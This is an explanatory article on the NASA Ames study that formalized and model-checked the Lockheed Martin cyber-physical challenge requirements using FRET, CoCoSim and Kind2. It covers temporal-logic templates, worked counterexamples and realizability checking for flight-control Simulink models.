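# The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenge Problems, as Formalized by Anastasia Mavridou and Colleagues

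## The ten problems, the study and its tools

The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenge Problems are a public set of flight-control designs, each with a list of requirements in plain English. Researchers use them to try out formal methods, which are techniques for proving mathematically that a system meets its requirements. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (2020), Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues rewrote 69 of the 74 requirements across the ten problems as logical formulas, a step known as formalization. They then checked the designs against the formulas with a model checker, a program that tries to prove that a design meets a formula in every possible execution or to find an execution that violates it. The checker could run on 64 of the 69 formulas. It proved 23, found violations of another 23 and was inconclusive on 18. The remaining five concern the complete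 autopilot, which the checker could not analyze as a whole.

### Where the problems came from

In a cyber-physical system, software controls or monitors a physical process, as an autopilot controls an airplane. Lockheed Martin Aeronautics created the problems to evaluate and advance formal-methods tools for such systems. Chris Elliott of Skunk Works, the company's advanced-projects division, spoke about example models and the difficulties ahead at the Safe and Secure Systems and Software Symposium (S5) in 2015. He presented the problem set at the same symposium in 2016.

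Each problem has three parts: a document with a description and the requirements in English, a Simulink model, and a file of parameters for running the model. Simulink is a MathWorks tool in which engineers draw a control system as connected blocks and then simulate it. A block might add two signals, choose between them, or hold a value until the next time step. According to a figure Mavridou and colleagues cite, more than 60% of engineers use Simulink to develop and simulate cyber-physical systems, so a method that doesn't work on Simulink models would be of little use in this industry.

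| Problem | Abbreviation | Purpose | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tustin Integrator | TUI | Integrates a signal over time, within limits | 45 |
| Effector Blender | EB | Finds the best setting of a vehicle's control surfaces | 75 |
| Euler Transformation | EUL | Builds the matrix for a rotation about three axes | 97 |
| System Wide Integrity Monitor | SWIM | Warns when airspeed nears the point where an evasive climb becomes impossible | 141 |
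| Control Loop Regulators | REG | Provides the inner loop of a feedback controller | 271 |
| Finite State Machine | FSM | Switches an autopilot between states near dangerous obstacles | 279 |
| Nonlinear Guidance Algorithm | NLG | Guides a drone after a moving target at a safe distance | 355 |
| Triplex Signal Monitor | TSM | Compares redundant signals and keeps errors from spreading | 479 |
| Feedforward Neural Network | NN | Predicts one number from two inputs | 699 |
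| DeHavilland Beaver Autopilot | AP | Simulates a whole airplane with its autopilot | 1,357 |

The autopilot accounts for more than a third of all the blocks. It also models the physics of the airplane and the wind around it, whereas most of the others are components that would belong to a larger system. Size does not reliably predict how hard a model is to check. The Effector Blender is the second smallest model, yet the checker could neither prove nor disprove any of the requirements tried on it.

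### Faults put in on purpose

Some of the failures may be deliberate. Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations*, describe a benchmark of eleven Simulink models from a major aerospace and defense company that a non-disclosure agreement prevented them from naming. The company inserted faults into the models, based on its experience of mistakes engineers commonly make. It gives the models to vendors of testing and verification tools, who must find as many violations as they can without being told the location or type of the faults. The company confirmed that the violations Nejati and colleagues reported were valid.

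Ten of those eleven models match the ten problems by name and description. The eleventh simulates two connected tanks of liquid. Mavridou and colleagues write that the 2019 study analyzed components of the same challenge. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021), by Gaaloul, Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, lists the same eleven models and names Lockheed Martin as their source. The unnamed company is therefore almost certainly Lockheed Martin.

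It is unclear whether the two teams had identical versions of the models, because their block counts differ. Nejati and colleagues count 57 blocks in the Tustin integrator, against 45 in the NASA study, and 834 in the Euler model, against 97. For the autopilot, Gaaloul and colleagues give 1,549, against 1,357. These gaps could come from different counting rules or from different models. The lists of requirements also differ, with 60 for these ten models in the 2019 study and 74 in the NASA study.

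Mavridou and colleagues do not mention inserted faults. If their copies contained them, some of the 23 violations are ones Lockheed Martin hoped a good tool would find, and a tool that "proved" all 74 requirements would have failed the exercise. Because of this possibility, the 23 violations can't be taken as a defect rate for real flight software.

### Why such models are hard to check

A checker usually treats the question of whether a Simulink model meets a requirement as a satisfiability problem. It translates the model into a set of constraints, M, and the requirement into a formula, φ. It then gives an SMT solver the formula M ∧ ¬φ, which states that the model behaves as drawn and the requirement fails. The solver looks for values that satisfy these logical and arithmetic constraints. If such values exist, they describe a violation. If the solver can show that none exist, the requirement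 holds. This method works only if the solver can reason about everything in M, and flight-control models contain many elements that solvers handle badly.

Trigonometry is the clearest difficulty. The Euler and autopilot models use sines and cosines, which SMT solvers typically do not support. Square roots, which appear in the guidance, airspeed and autopilot models, are nearly as difficult. Even a switch block adds work, because the solver has to analyze both branches.

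Matrices are a different kind of problem, because control engineers use them constantly but solvers generally work with single numbers. A tool therefore has to expand every matrix operation into operations on individual entries. Multiplying two three-by-three matrices takes nine equations, each with a sum of three products. Inverting a matrix is harder. Bourbouh's NASA slides, *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis* (2019), list inverses of three-by-three and five-by-five matrices among the obstacles in the Effector Blender and the autopilot.

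Simulink models can mix discrete blocks, which update at fixed steps, with blocks that change continuously. Both the regulators and the autopilot contain continuous blocks, but the NASA tools can analyze only discrete ones. Mavridou and colleagues therefore replaced the continuous blocks with discrete counterparts, so a proof covers the discrete version of the model and not exactly the original. Better software would not remove this difficulty altogether. As Nejati and colleagues point out, model checking of systems that mix continuous and discrete behavior is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case.

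The autopilot adds feedback, since its commands move the simulated airplane and the airplane's motion shapes the next commands. An algebraic loop occurs when a signal depends on itself within a single time step. Bourbouh gives the example x = u + 2x, which Simulink solves numerically to get x = −u. The NASA tools translate models into Lustre, a language that forbids this equation because a program must compute each value from values it already has.

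### The study's questions and its team

The study relied mainly on two open-source tools from NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET, translates structured English into logic and gives the user an explanation of the result. CoCoSim translates a Simulink model and its attached requirements into a form that model checkers can read. Mavridou and colleagues asked whether FRET could capture the Lockheed Martin requirements, whether writing them felt intuitive, and whether the tool's explanations helped. They also asked how well the two tools worked together to produce code for the model checker and relate its results back to the requirements, and whether CoCoSim could analyze the requirements successfully.

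Anastasia Mavridou is the first of seven authors, followed by Hamza Bourbouh, Dimitra Giannakopoulou, Thomas Pressburger, Mohammad Hejase, Pierre-Loïc Garoche and Johann Schumann. Garoche was at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The others were at NASA Ames, some as employees of the contractor KBR. Mavridou and colleagues prepared the paper for the IEEE's international requirements engineering conference in August and September 2020.

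Every author except Hejase had also co-authored a paper introducing FRET or CoCoSim, so the study is largely toolmakers evaluating their own tools. That is common in the field, and the choice of test helps offset it, because Lockheed Martin wrote the requirements and the team could not pick only those that suited its language.

Three researchers carried out the case study. A control engineer, the subject-matter expert, worked with a requirements expert to rewrite the English sentences and match the names in them to signals in the models. A verification expert ran the analysis and worked out what the requirements meant at the level of the model. When the checker found a violation, the requirements expert interpreted it at the level of the requirement. No Lockheed Martin employee is among the authors, so where an English sentence was ambiguous, the study had to rely on the control engineer's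 reading instead of that of the people who wrote it.

### FRETish, and a logic of the past

FRET accepts a restricted English called FRETish. To introduce it, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis*, a companion paper, use AP-002, a requirement for the autopilot:

"In roll_hold mode RollAutopilot shall always satisfy autopilot_engaged & no_other_lateral_mode"

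Roll hold is the mode in which the autopilot keeps the airplane's bank angle steady. The requirement is that, throughout this mode, the autopilot is engaged and no other mode for steering sideways is active. A FRETish sentence has up to six fields, and AP-002 uses five of them:

- **Scope** is the part of the execution in which the requirement applies, here "In roll_hold mode". A requirement with no scope applies to the whole execution.
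- **Condition** is an expression that triggers the need for a response. AP-002 has none.
- **Component** is the part of the system that has to comply, here RollAutopilot.
- **Shall** is a fixed word, and mandatory.
- **Timing** fixes when the response has to hold. Besides "always", a user can write "immediately" or "within" some number of time units, among other options.
- **Response** is what has to be true, here everything after "satisfy".

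Scope, condition and timing are optional. Together they determine the logical form of the requirement, whatever the particular signals happen to be.

The checker receives formulas in past-time temporal logic, which can refer only to the current step of an execution and the steps before it. The formulas mainly use four operators. "Yesterday" (Y) is true if its argument was true one step ago. "Historically" (H) is true if its argument has been true at every step up to and including now, and "once" (O) is true if its argument has been true at at least one of those steps. "Since" (S) takes two arguments, and p S q is true if q was true at some step, now or earlier, and p has been true at every step after it.

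Suppose that a signal called *good* is true whenever the sensor data are reliable, and that *reset* is true whenever the pilot presses a reset button. Over six steps they might run as follows, with T for true and F for false:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | T | T | T | F | T | T |
| reset | F | T | F | F | F | T |
| Y good | F | T | T | T | F | T |
| H good | T | T | T | F | F | F |
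| O reset | F | T | T | T | T | T |
| good S reset | F | T | T | F | F | T |

One bad reading at step 3 makes "H good" false from then on, while "good S reset" becomes true again as soon as the pilot presses the reset button again. Y is false at step 0 whatever its argument, because there is no previous step. FRET's formulas use this to identify the start of an execution, the only step where "Y true" is false. The operators also have timed versions. For example, O[0,3] covers only the current step and the three before it.

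In this notation AP-002 becomes H(roll_hold ⇒ (autopilot_engaged ∧ no_other_lateral_mode)). The formula means that at every step so far, if roll hold was on, the autopilot was engaged and no other lateral mode was active.

From there, the process is mostly automatic. A user writes the requirement in FRETish, and FRET generates the formula. The user then matches each name in the formula to a signal in the Simulink model. The tools convert the formula into a monitor, a block attached to the model that reports at each step whether the requirement holds. CoCoSim translates the model and its monitor into Lustre and passes them to the model checker Kind2, which looks for an execution in which the requirement fails. Kind2 may prove the requirement, as it did for AP-002 in less than a second, or return a counterexample, a sequence of inputs and outputs that breaks the requirement and that engineers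 can replay in simulation. It may also do neither within the two hours that the team allowed.

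## Turning the English requirements into formulas

Mavridou and colleagues translated AP-002 into FRETish almost word for word, but AP-003c, another autopilot requirement, took them four attempts. It concerns the roll hold reference, the bank angle the autopilot tries to keep while roll hold is on. If the roll angle exceeds 30 degrees when roll hold engages, the reference must be 30 degrees in the same direction. For example, a pilot who switches on roll hold in a 50-degree left bank should end up in a 30-degree left bank.

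### Three attempts at one sentence

The team broke the sentence into three expressions and gave each a letter:

- p is abs(roll_angle) > 30, where abs drops the minus sign of a negative angle.
- q is roll_hold_mode_engagement.
- r is roll_hold_reference = 30 * sign(roll_angle), where sign gives 1 or −1 for the direction of the bank.

Version 1 was "If p & q Autopilot shall immediately satisfy r". FRET's explanation showed that a FRETish condition is a trigger, which takes effect only at a step where it turns from false to true, or at the first step if it is already true there. Version 1 therefore doesn't require r at every step where p and q are true, although it looks like a direct translation. The team confirmed this in FRET's simulator, where a user sets the signals step by step and a colored row shows whether the requirement holds. When they made p and q true for two steps in a row, the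 row stayed green, meaning the requirement held, even though r was true only at the first step.

But they wanted r to hold at every step where p and q were both true, so they moved the condition into the response. Version 2 was "Autopilot shall always satisfy (p & q) ⇒ r", and the same scenario now turned the row red. In their conference slides, Mavridou and colleagues print version 2 with "immediately" in place of "always". With no scope or condition, that sentence would apply only to the first step of the execution.

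Version 2 was still ambiguous because q, "roll hold mode engagement", could mean either the moment the mode comes on or the whole period it is on. Versions 1 and 2 both express the English correctly if q is true only at that moment, but not if it is true throughout the mode. Version 3 removes the ambiguity by making the mode the scope of the requirement: "when in roll_hold mode Autopilot shall immediately satisfy p ⇒ r". FRET's diagram for this version showed the requirement in force during every interval of roll hold, with the response due at the first step of each interval.

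So version 3, like version 1, concerns a single step, but that step is when the mode comes on, not when a steep bank and an active mode first coincide.

The formula for version 3 is:

H((roll_hold ∧ (FTP ∨ Y ¬roll_hold)) ⇒ (p ⇒ r))

FTP stands for "first time point" and is true only at step 0. The part before the first arrow is true at steps where roll hold is on and either it was off one step earlier or the current step is step 0. At those steps, if the roll angle is beyond 30 degrees, the reference must be 30 degrees in the same direction. The paper prints a negation sign in front of FTP in this formula. This must be a mistake, because neither the paper's table of templates nor the code that FRET generated has one. With the extra sign, the formula would apply at every step of roll hold except step 0, which would make it nearly the same as version 2.

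### A test case, and a disagreement

A hypothetical example, not from the study, shows how the versions differ. The pilot engages roll hold at a bank of 20 degrees, and a gust then pushes the airplane to 35 degrees. Here q means that roll hold is on.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll hold | off | on | on |
| Roll angle | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Reference | any value | 20 | 20 |
| Version 1 requires a reference of 30 | no | no | yes |
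| Version 2 requires a reference of 30 | no | no | yes |
| Version 3 requires a reference of 30 | no | no | no |

This autopilot works correctly. It took 20 degrees as its reference when the pilot engaged the mode, and it keeps that reference so that it can return the airplane to that angle. Version 3 holds, but versions 1 and 2 fail at step 2 because they would require a gust to change the bank angle that the pilot asked for.

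Nejati and colleagues had already formalized the same requirement for their 2019 comparison of testing and model checking. According to Mavridou and colleagues, they wrote that whenever the roll angle exceeds 30, the reference is 30. This is an invariant, a property that must hold at every step. The NASA team rightly believes that it misrepresents the requirement, since the English ties the roll angle to the time of engagement. The invariant fails at step 2 of the constructed example, so a checker that used it would report a fault in a correct autopilot.

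The invariant also omits negative angles, so it does not constrain an airplane that banks the other way. The first fault the model checker found was on that side.

### The counterexample, and a proof that settles little

Kind2 refuted version 3 in under a second. Its counterexample has two steps, 0.025 seconds apart. At the first, roll hold is off and the roll angle is 0. At the second, roll hold is on, the roll angle is −90, and the reference is 0.0 when it should be −30.

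The value 0.0 is the roll angle from one step before roll hold engages. In the Simulink model, one block outputs the roll angle with a delay of one step while roll hold is off. When the mode comes on, the block freezes its output, so the autopilot stores this earlier angle rather than the angle at engagement.

The team then wrote version 4, which keeps the scope and timing of version 3 but changes the response. If the roll angle exceeds 30 degrees on entry to the mode, the reference must equal previous(roll_angle), the roll angle one step earlier. Kind2 proved this version.

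The team wrote version 4 after seeing what the model does, so this proof shows only that they described the model's behavior correctly. Lockheed Martin's requirement is different, and the proof doesn't show that the model meets it. Mavridou and colleagues still believe that the model is incomplete or wrong, and their results list AP-003c as violated.

The proof strengthens the case against the model because version 4 holds for all inputs, including ordinary ones. The counterexample alone could be dismissed as unphysical, since no airplane of this kind rolls 90 degrees in a fortieth of a second. The checker could use such inputs because it analyzed the roll autopilot separately from the physics of the airplane. But suppose that the airplane is in a steady 60-degree bank when the pilot engages roll hold. The angle one step ago was also 60 degrees, so by version 4 the reference is 60 degrees,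 twice what AP-003c allows. Correcting the delay would not change this result, because the 30-degree limit is missing from the signal that the team checked.

### A pull-up that latches, sometimes

A close reading of the English was enough to settle the meaning of AP-003c, but not of FSM-001, a requirement from the Finite State Machine problem. When a sensor reading exceeds its limits, the machine has to "latch" a pull-up (switch it on and keep it on), provided that the pilot is not in control, the system is supported and the autopilot has not failed. The team combined the last three conditions into one expression, *autopilot*.

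Bourbouh and his co-authors describe two readings in the companion paper. In the first, everything happens at the same step: "FSM shall always satisfy (limits & autopilot) ⇒ pullup". On rereading the sentence, they thought the pull-up might be due one step after the limits signal. Their second version therefore requires the pull-up when the limits signal was true one step ago and the autopilot condition was true then and is still true now. Kind2 refuted both versions. In his 2019 slides, Bourbouh also asks whether the autopilot has to stay active while the pull-up latches, which neither version resolves.

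In the four-step counterexample to the second version, the limits signal comes on twice, but the pull-up follows only the first time. To find out why, the team simulated a longer scenario in which the signal came on repeatedly. They found that the pull-up latches only if the limits signal was true one step ago and had been false for at least three steps before that. They wrote this into a weaker requirement, and Kind2 proved it.

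Like version 4 of AP-003c, the weaker requirement describes what the model does. Nothing in the English allows the machine to ignore a warning because another came shortly before. The gap may be harmless, for example if a second command is pointless while the first maneuver is still under way. It may also be a fault, which would be serious in a system meant to keep an airplane away from obstacles. Only someone who knows what Lockheed Martin intended could tell which it is.

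Neither formula captures the word "latch", so a proof of either one would have left part of the English requirement unchecked. Both formulas require the pull-up at particular steps but don't constrain the steps that follow. A pull-up that switched off a moment later would still satisfy them.

### The five requirements left out

Of the five requirements that the team left out, only TUI-004 could not be written in FRETish. It tests the Tustin integrator on a case with a known answer. If the input stays at 1.0 for 10 seconds in normal operation, with ten computations per second, the output should be within 0.1 of 10. FRETish in 2020 had no way to express a condition that has to last for a period of time, such as the 10 seconds here.

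*Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, a later tutorial by Mavridou, contains a sentence that shows why the timing field was no substitute: "When input = 1, the integrator shall, after 10 ticks, satisfy output = 10". The 10 ticks start when the input becomes 1, but the input does not have to stay at 1. If it drops to 0 one tick later, the output still has to reach 10, and a correct integrator would fail.

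The team left out the other four for reasons unrelated to the expressive power of FRETish. AP-009 concerns something outside the Simulink model, so the team couldn't check it against the model. EB-003, from the Effector Blender, is trivial. The team couldn't work out what EUL-005 and EB-005 mean, even with the control engineer's help.

The count of 69 formalized requirements is a little generous, though, because it includes several whose meaning is partly defined in handwritten code. These requirements refer to the previous value of a signal, as version 4 does, and FRETish could not express that either. The team instead defined extra variables in CoCoSpec, the extension of Lustre in which FRET writes its output for the checker.

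Some of the autopilot requirements also lost details when they were formalized. AP-004b limits how far the airplane may overshoot a commanded roll angle to 10% "in calm air". The FRETish version that Bourbouh and his co-authors print limits overshoot to 0.1 in roll hold mode but doesn't mention calm air, so the limit also applies in rough air.

AP-004c is even harder to formalize. It sets a minimum bandwidth for small roll commands, which is a measure of how rapid a command the airplane can follow. Engineers define bandwidth by how a system responds to different frequencies, which is awkward to express as a statement about individual time steps. In 2019, Bourbouh cited AP-004c as a requirement that the team could not formalize, yet it is not among the five that the 2020 paper lists. This may be because the results table has a single row for AP-004, so the team could have left out one of its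 parts without changing the total.

### Seven patterns out of 112

A template key in FRET is a combination of scope, condition and timing. In 2020 FRETish had eight options for scope, two for condition and seven for timing, which makes 112 keys. Mavridou and colleagues needed seven of them.

In the table below, ψ is the response, φ the condition, m the mode and d a number of steps. T is short for φ ∧ (FTP ∨ Y ¬φ), which is true when the condition triggers. E is the same expression with m in place of φ, and is true when the mode starts. "Null" marks an empty field, and "regular" means the requirement has a trigger condition.

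| Template key | When the response must hold | Formula | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| null, null, always | At every step | H ψ | All ten |
| null, regular, immediately | Each time the condition triggers | H(T ⇒ ψ) | FSM, AP |
| null, regular, always | From the first trigger on, for good | H(H ¬φ ∨ (ψ S (ψ ∧ T))) | NLG |
| null, null, for | From the start until d steps have passed | H(O[0,d] FTP ⇒ ψ) | NN |
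| in, null, always | Throughout the mode | H(m ⇒ ψ) | AP |
| in, null, immediately | Each time the mode comes on | H(E ⇒ ψ) | AP |
| in, regular, always | From a trigger until the mode ends | More than ten lines long | AP |

The first key alone covers 75% of the formalizations. The proportions were similar a year earlier, when Bourbouh reported that the team had used 8 of 120 patterns, mainly invariants. Mavridou and colleagues also found that the requirements for a NASA mission fell into a few recurring patterns, so they added templates to FRET that a project can define once and then fill in.

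For three quarters of these requirements, the formula is just "at every step, ψ", and an engineer hardly needs a tool to produce it. The tool is more useful for the remaining quarter. Few people could write the last formula in the table correctly by hand, and the first three versions of AP-003c show how easily someone can choose the wrong key. Version 1 uses the second key in the table, version 2 the first and version 3 the sixth.

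Version 2 also shows a risk of using the most popular key, which is the simplest pattern. A sentence of the form "shall always satisfy" can look complete even when the name of a signal in it leaves a question about timing unanswered.

### What FRETish can express now

FRET has since reached version 3.0, according to NASA's *FRET* page, and its developers have addressed both gaps that the study found.

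*Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, by Pressburger, Katis and colleagues, defines two built-in FRET functions for previous values. The function preReal(init, x) gives the value of x one step ago, or init at the first step, and preBool does the same for true-or-false expressions. The response in version 4 could now be written as roll_hold_reference = preReal(0.0, roll_angle), with no handwritten code. When the paper was written, FRET could translate requirements with preBool only into past-time logic, but the Lockheed Martin study used that logic.

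Mavridou lists persisted(n, p) among the expressions FRETish accepts for lasting conditions. Judging by its name, it is true when p has held over the last n steps. TUI-004 could then read roughly "when persisted(100, input = 1 & normal), the integrator shall immediately satisfy abs(output − 10) <= 0.1". The trigger that caused trouble in AP-003c helps here because it applies the requirement only once, and the output keeps rising after 10 seconds. The sentence would still need to specify that the integrator started from zero.

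There is also persists(n, p), which looks forward. In *FRET public release v2.9.1*, Mavridou, posting on GitHub as anmavrid, reports a stricter definition. Now persists is false if fewer steps remain in the scope than p has to last, even if p holds to the end.

A more recent keyword, "whenever", deals with the confusion between versions 1 and 2 by requiring the response at every step where the condition is true. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues introduced it in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025). "Whenever p & q Autopilot shall immediately satisfy r" now means what version 2 meant. Three more timing options had already brought FRETish to 160 template keys. The new keyword adds 80 and a new field for probabilities adds 320, for a total of 560.

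"Whenever" was needed because even people who knew the tool well kept running into the same problem. Pressburger and colleagues wanted to require that an aircraft stay in its current flight mode as long as no condition for leaving it was true. They point out that the obvious sentence, beginning with "when", would constrain the aircraft only at the step where that situation began, so they had to rephrase it with "always" and preBool.

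Mavridou's tutorial contains another case from the Lockheed Martin problems. In the English requirement, the autopilot must maintain altitude whenever the pilot has selected altitude hold. The tutorial translates this as "if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude". That is the third key in the table, under which the response must hold from the first trigger onward. Under a strict reading, the airplane could never change altitude again, even after the pilot had switched altitude hold off. The new keyword, with "immediately" as the timing, gives the intended meaning. But "if" and "when" are still triggers, so an engineer who writes them out of habit will still get a different requirement from the one intended.

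## Checking the models and tracing each failure

A model checker can't check a formula about roll_angle until someone matches that name to a signal in the Simulink model. In the autopilot, the matching signal is Phi, in the Roll Autopilot component. Bourbouh and his co-authors point out that the names rarely match, because different engineers write the requirements and build the models. CoCoSim therefore extracts a list of components and signals from the model, with each signal's location, data type and direction (input or output). The user picks the right signal for each name from a drop-down menu.

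### From formula to verdict

FRET uses these matches to generate a contract in CoCoSpec. A contract lists the inputs and outputs of one component, what the component may assume about its inputs, and what it must guarantee. Requirements that share a mode can form a block that applies only while its activation condition is true.

CoCoSim compiles the contract into ordinary Simulink blocks and attaches them to the component as a monitor. A reference to the previous step, for example, becomes a delay block. Because the monitor is part of the model, engineers can also use it in simulations and tests.

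CoCoSim then translates everything into Lustre for Kind2. One of Kind2's methods is k-induction. Kind2 checks that no execution breaks the requirement in its first k steps, and that any k consecutive steps that satisfy the requirement are followed by another step that satisfies it. If both checks succeed, the requirement always holds. If the first check fails, Kind2 has found a counterexample.

If only the second check fails, Kind2 can't tell whether the requirement is true, and a true requirement can stay undecided. For example, a made-up counter might start at 0 and add 2 at every step, with the requirement that it never equals 7. The second check fails for k = 3 because the sequence 1, 3, 5 respects the requirement but leads to 7, and longer sequences of odd numbers make it fail for every larger k. The real counter never reaches an odd number, but k-induction alone doesn't use that fact.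 Kind2 also looks for helpful invariants, and "the counter is always even" would be enough to prove the requirement.

The team ran Kind2 on a MacBook Pro with 16 GB of memory and set a time limit of two hours. When Kind2 found a counterexample, CoCoSim built a small test model around the original so that an engineer could replay the failure. The team could also trace the counterexample's values back to the requirement in FRET.

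### Testing the translation

An error in the generated code could produce a false verdict, so the team tested its code generator. The test program produced short executions over steps 0 to 12, some chosen to cover boundary cases and 60,000 at random. For each one, an oracle used the definition of the template key to determine whether the requirement held. Kind2, running as an interpreter, evaluated the generated code on the same execution, and any disagreement between the two results pointed to a mistake.

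One disagreement exposed an off-by-one error in the timed "once" operator. The requirement was for a response within two steps of the start, so a response at step 0, 1 or 2 is in time. The generated code checks at every step that, if no response has come so far, the start is at most one step back. In the test execution, the response first came at step 2.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | F | F | T |
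| No response so far | T | T | F |
| Start at most one step back, correct operator | T | T | F |
| Start at most one step back, faulty operator | T | F | F |
| Rule holds, correct operator | T | T | T |
| Rule holds, faulty operator | T | F | T |

The faulty operator excluded the far end of its interval, so "at most one step back" meant "now". The rule failed at step 1, and the code reported a violation even though the response came in time. Bourbouh and his co-authors admit making this mistake despite knowing the operators well.

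The error would probably not have changed any verdict in the study. Of the seven template keys the team used, only the neural network's contains a timed operator, and Kind2 never decided the neural network's requirements. In a project with more deadlines, the same error could have led engineers to look for faults in correct models.

These tests cover only the step from template key to code. They would not detect a wrong signal picked from the menu by a user, or a Simulink block mistranslated by CoCoSim.

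### A conflict between two requirements

When Kind2 returns a counterexample, the model and the formula disagree, but either could be wrong. Two requirements for the Finite State Machine show how a failure can lie entirely in the requirements. FSM-002 sends the autopilot from the state TRANSITION to STANDBY when the pilot is in control. FSM-003 sends it from TRANSITION to NOMINAL when the system is supported and the sensor data are good. Mavridou and colleagues formalized them as invariants, which in logical notation are:

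- FSM-002: H((state = TRANSITION ∧ standby) ⇒ STATE = STANDBY)
- FSM-003: H((state = TRANSITION ∧ supported ∧ good) ⇒ STATE = NOMINAL)

Here the input "state" is the machine's current state, and the output "STATE" is the state it moves to. The signal "standby" is true when the pilot is in control.

Kind2 proved FSM-002 and refuted FSM-003 with a one-step counterexample. In it, the machine is in TRANSITION, the pilot is in control, the system is supported and the sensor data are good. The model moves to STANDBY, as FSM-002 requires, which violates FSM-003. Moving to NOMINAL instead would violate FSM-002. Since the machine can't enter two states at once, the pair is unrealizable, which means no system could meet both requirements for every allowed input. A pilot may well take control while everything is working, so this input is realistic.

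The team added "not standby" to the precondition of FSM-003, and Kind2 then proved it. The repair gives the pilot priority over the automatic change to NOMINAL, which is a sensible rule for an autopilot but isn't in the two English sentences. The opposite repair, an exception in FSM-002 for a supported system with good data, would be equally valid logically, and this model would then fail FSM-002. The team chose the repair that matches what the model already does, so Lockheed Martin would still have to confirm it.

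Requirements with overlapping preconditions conflict only when they specify incompatible outputs. Mavridou and colleagues found several pairs with overlapping preconditions in the challenge problems and note that requirements often complement each other.

### Other ways to locate a fault

Most of the formalized requirements have the form H(A ⇒ B), which means that B must be true whenever A is true. If Kind2 refutes one, the team can try a weaker requirement with a narrower precondition. The team repaired FSM-003 this way and used the same method on the pull-up in FSM-001. If Kind2 proves the weaker version, the original requirement fails only in cases that the new precondition excludes, and an engineer can consider whether those cases matter.

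When the team did not know which condition to add to a precondition, they gave Kind2 the requirement H(¬B), which states that the outcome B never happens, and hoped it would fail. A counterexample to H(¬B) is an execution in which B does happen, and its inputs suggest what the original precondition lacked. The search covers only a limited number of steps, so B may still be possible later even if Kind2 finds no counterexample.

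Proofs also need checking, because H(A ⇒ B) holds for any B if A can never be true. The team therefore used Kind2 to check whether the activation conditions in its contracts could occur, and found one autopilot mode that the model could never enter. A requirement that applied only in that mode would pass regardless of its content, so the proof would be worthless. An unreachable mode may also be a fault in itself, since it was presumably meant to be used.

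### Finding conflicts without a model

Kind2 revealed the conflict between FSM-002 and FSM-003 when it refuted one of them on a finished model. The conflict is in the requirements themselves, and Mavridou later used the same two sentences in her tutorial to show how FRET can find it without a model.

This kind of analysis, realizability checking, was still a plan in the 2020 study. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, describe how they added it to FRET. The user only has to declare which variables are inputs and which are outputs. The central definition says when a state s of the system is viable:

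Viable(s) = ∀a (A(s, a) ⇒ ∃s′ (G(s, a, s′) ∧ Viable(s′)))

Here a is the next input, A is the set of assumptions about inputs, G is the set of requirements, and s′ is the next state, including the outputs. The formula means that for every allowed input there is a next state that meets all the requirements and is also viable, so the system can keep meeting them indefinitely. A set of requirements is realizable if some permitted starting state is viable. For FSM-002 and FSM-003, the input from Kind2's counterexample leaves no possible s′, because the output would have to be both STANDBY and NOMINAL.

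Realizability is stricter than consistency. Katis's *Requirements elicitation, analysis and verification using FRET and CoCoSim* defines requirements as consistent if something can satisfy them, and as realizable if a system can satisfy them for every input. FSM-002 and FSM-003 are consistent because both hold in any execution where the pilot never takes control, so a consistency check would miss the conflict between them.

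Other conflicts develop over several steps and are harder to spot by reading. Katis gives a version of FSM-006 in which the autopilot must move from MANEUVER to STANDBY when the pilot is in control and the data are good, and stay there for the next five steps. In FSM-007, it must move from MANEUVER to TRANSITION within five steps when the system is supported and the data are good. If all these conditions hold, the autopilot must stay in STANDBY throughout the period in which it must reach TRANSITION.

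The 2021 study found the 13 state machine requirements unrealizable as a set. One algorithm, JSyn-vg, took 1,525 seconds to establish this. The team then split the requirements into three groups that share no output or internal variables. It could check each group separately because a choice made for one cannot affect another. This reduced the total time to under seven seconds and showed that two of the groups were unrealizable, which narrowed down where engineers had to look for the problem.

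JSyn-vg found the requirements realizable for both the Control Loop Regulators and the Triplex Signal Monitor, meaning that some system could meet each full set. Contradictory requirements therefore can't explain why Kind2 refuted five of the regulators' requirements and one of the monitor's in 2020. The cause may be a fault in the model, a wrong match between names and signals, or a formula that misstates what Lockheed Martin wanted. For the regulators, it may also be a false counterexample, because the team simplified some functions in that model so that Kind2 could analyze it.

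Realizability checking is limited by some of the same mathematics as model checking. It produced no overall result for the Effector Blender, the neural network or the autopilot. The autopilot's requirements split into three groups, and JSyn-vg proved two of the groups realizable in less than nine seconds. It reached its 12-hour limit without a result for the third, which contains nonlinear expressions.

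### The autopilot, one component at a time

The complete autopilot model contains an algebraic loop that runs through all its top-level components. Lustre forbids such circular definitions, so Kind2 should have rejected the model, but it did not. The team contacted a Kind2 developer, who confirmed a bug in the code that detects these loops. After the developers fixed the bug, Kind2 could no longer analyze the model as a whole.

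The bug mattered because a circular definition can make a model contradictory. For example, no values satisfy a model that contains the equation x = x + 1, so a checker would find no violation and could "prove" any requirement.

The team responded with modular analysis, which checks a requirement against one component. Eight of the autopilot's requirements concern only the roll autopilot, which does not contain the loop. Kind2 proved five of these and refuted three, each in under a second. The autopilot's other five requirements concern the whole airplane. MathWorks' own checker, Simulink Design Verifier (SLDV), accepted the whole model but left those five undecided.

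In the 2019 slides, Bourbouh reports that Kind2 decided all eight component-level requirements, whereas SLDV proved four and left four undecided. This suggests that Kind2's smaller scope helped, since SLDV checks even these requirements against the top-level model, according to Bourbouh and his co-authors. The tools differ in other ways too, so scope may not be the whole explanation.

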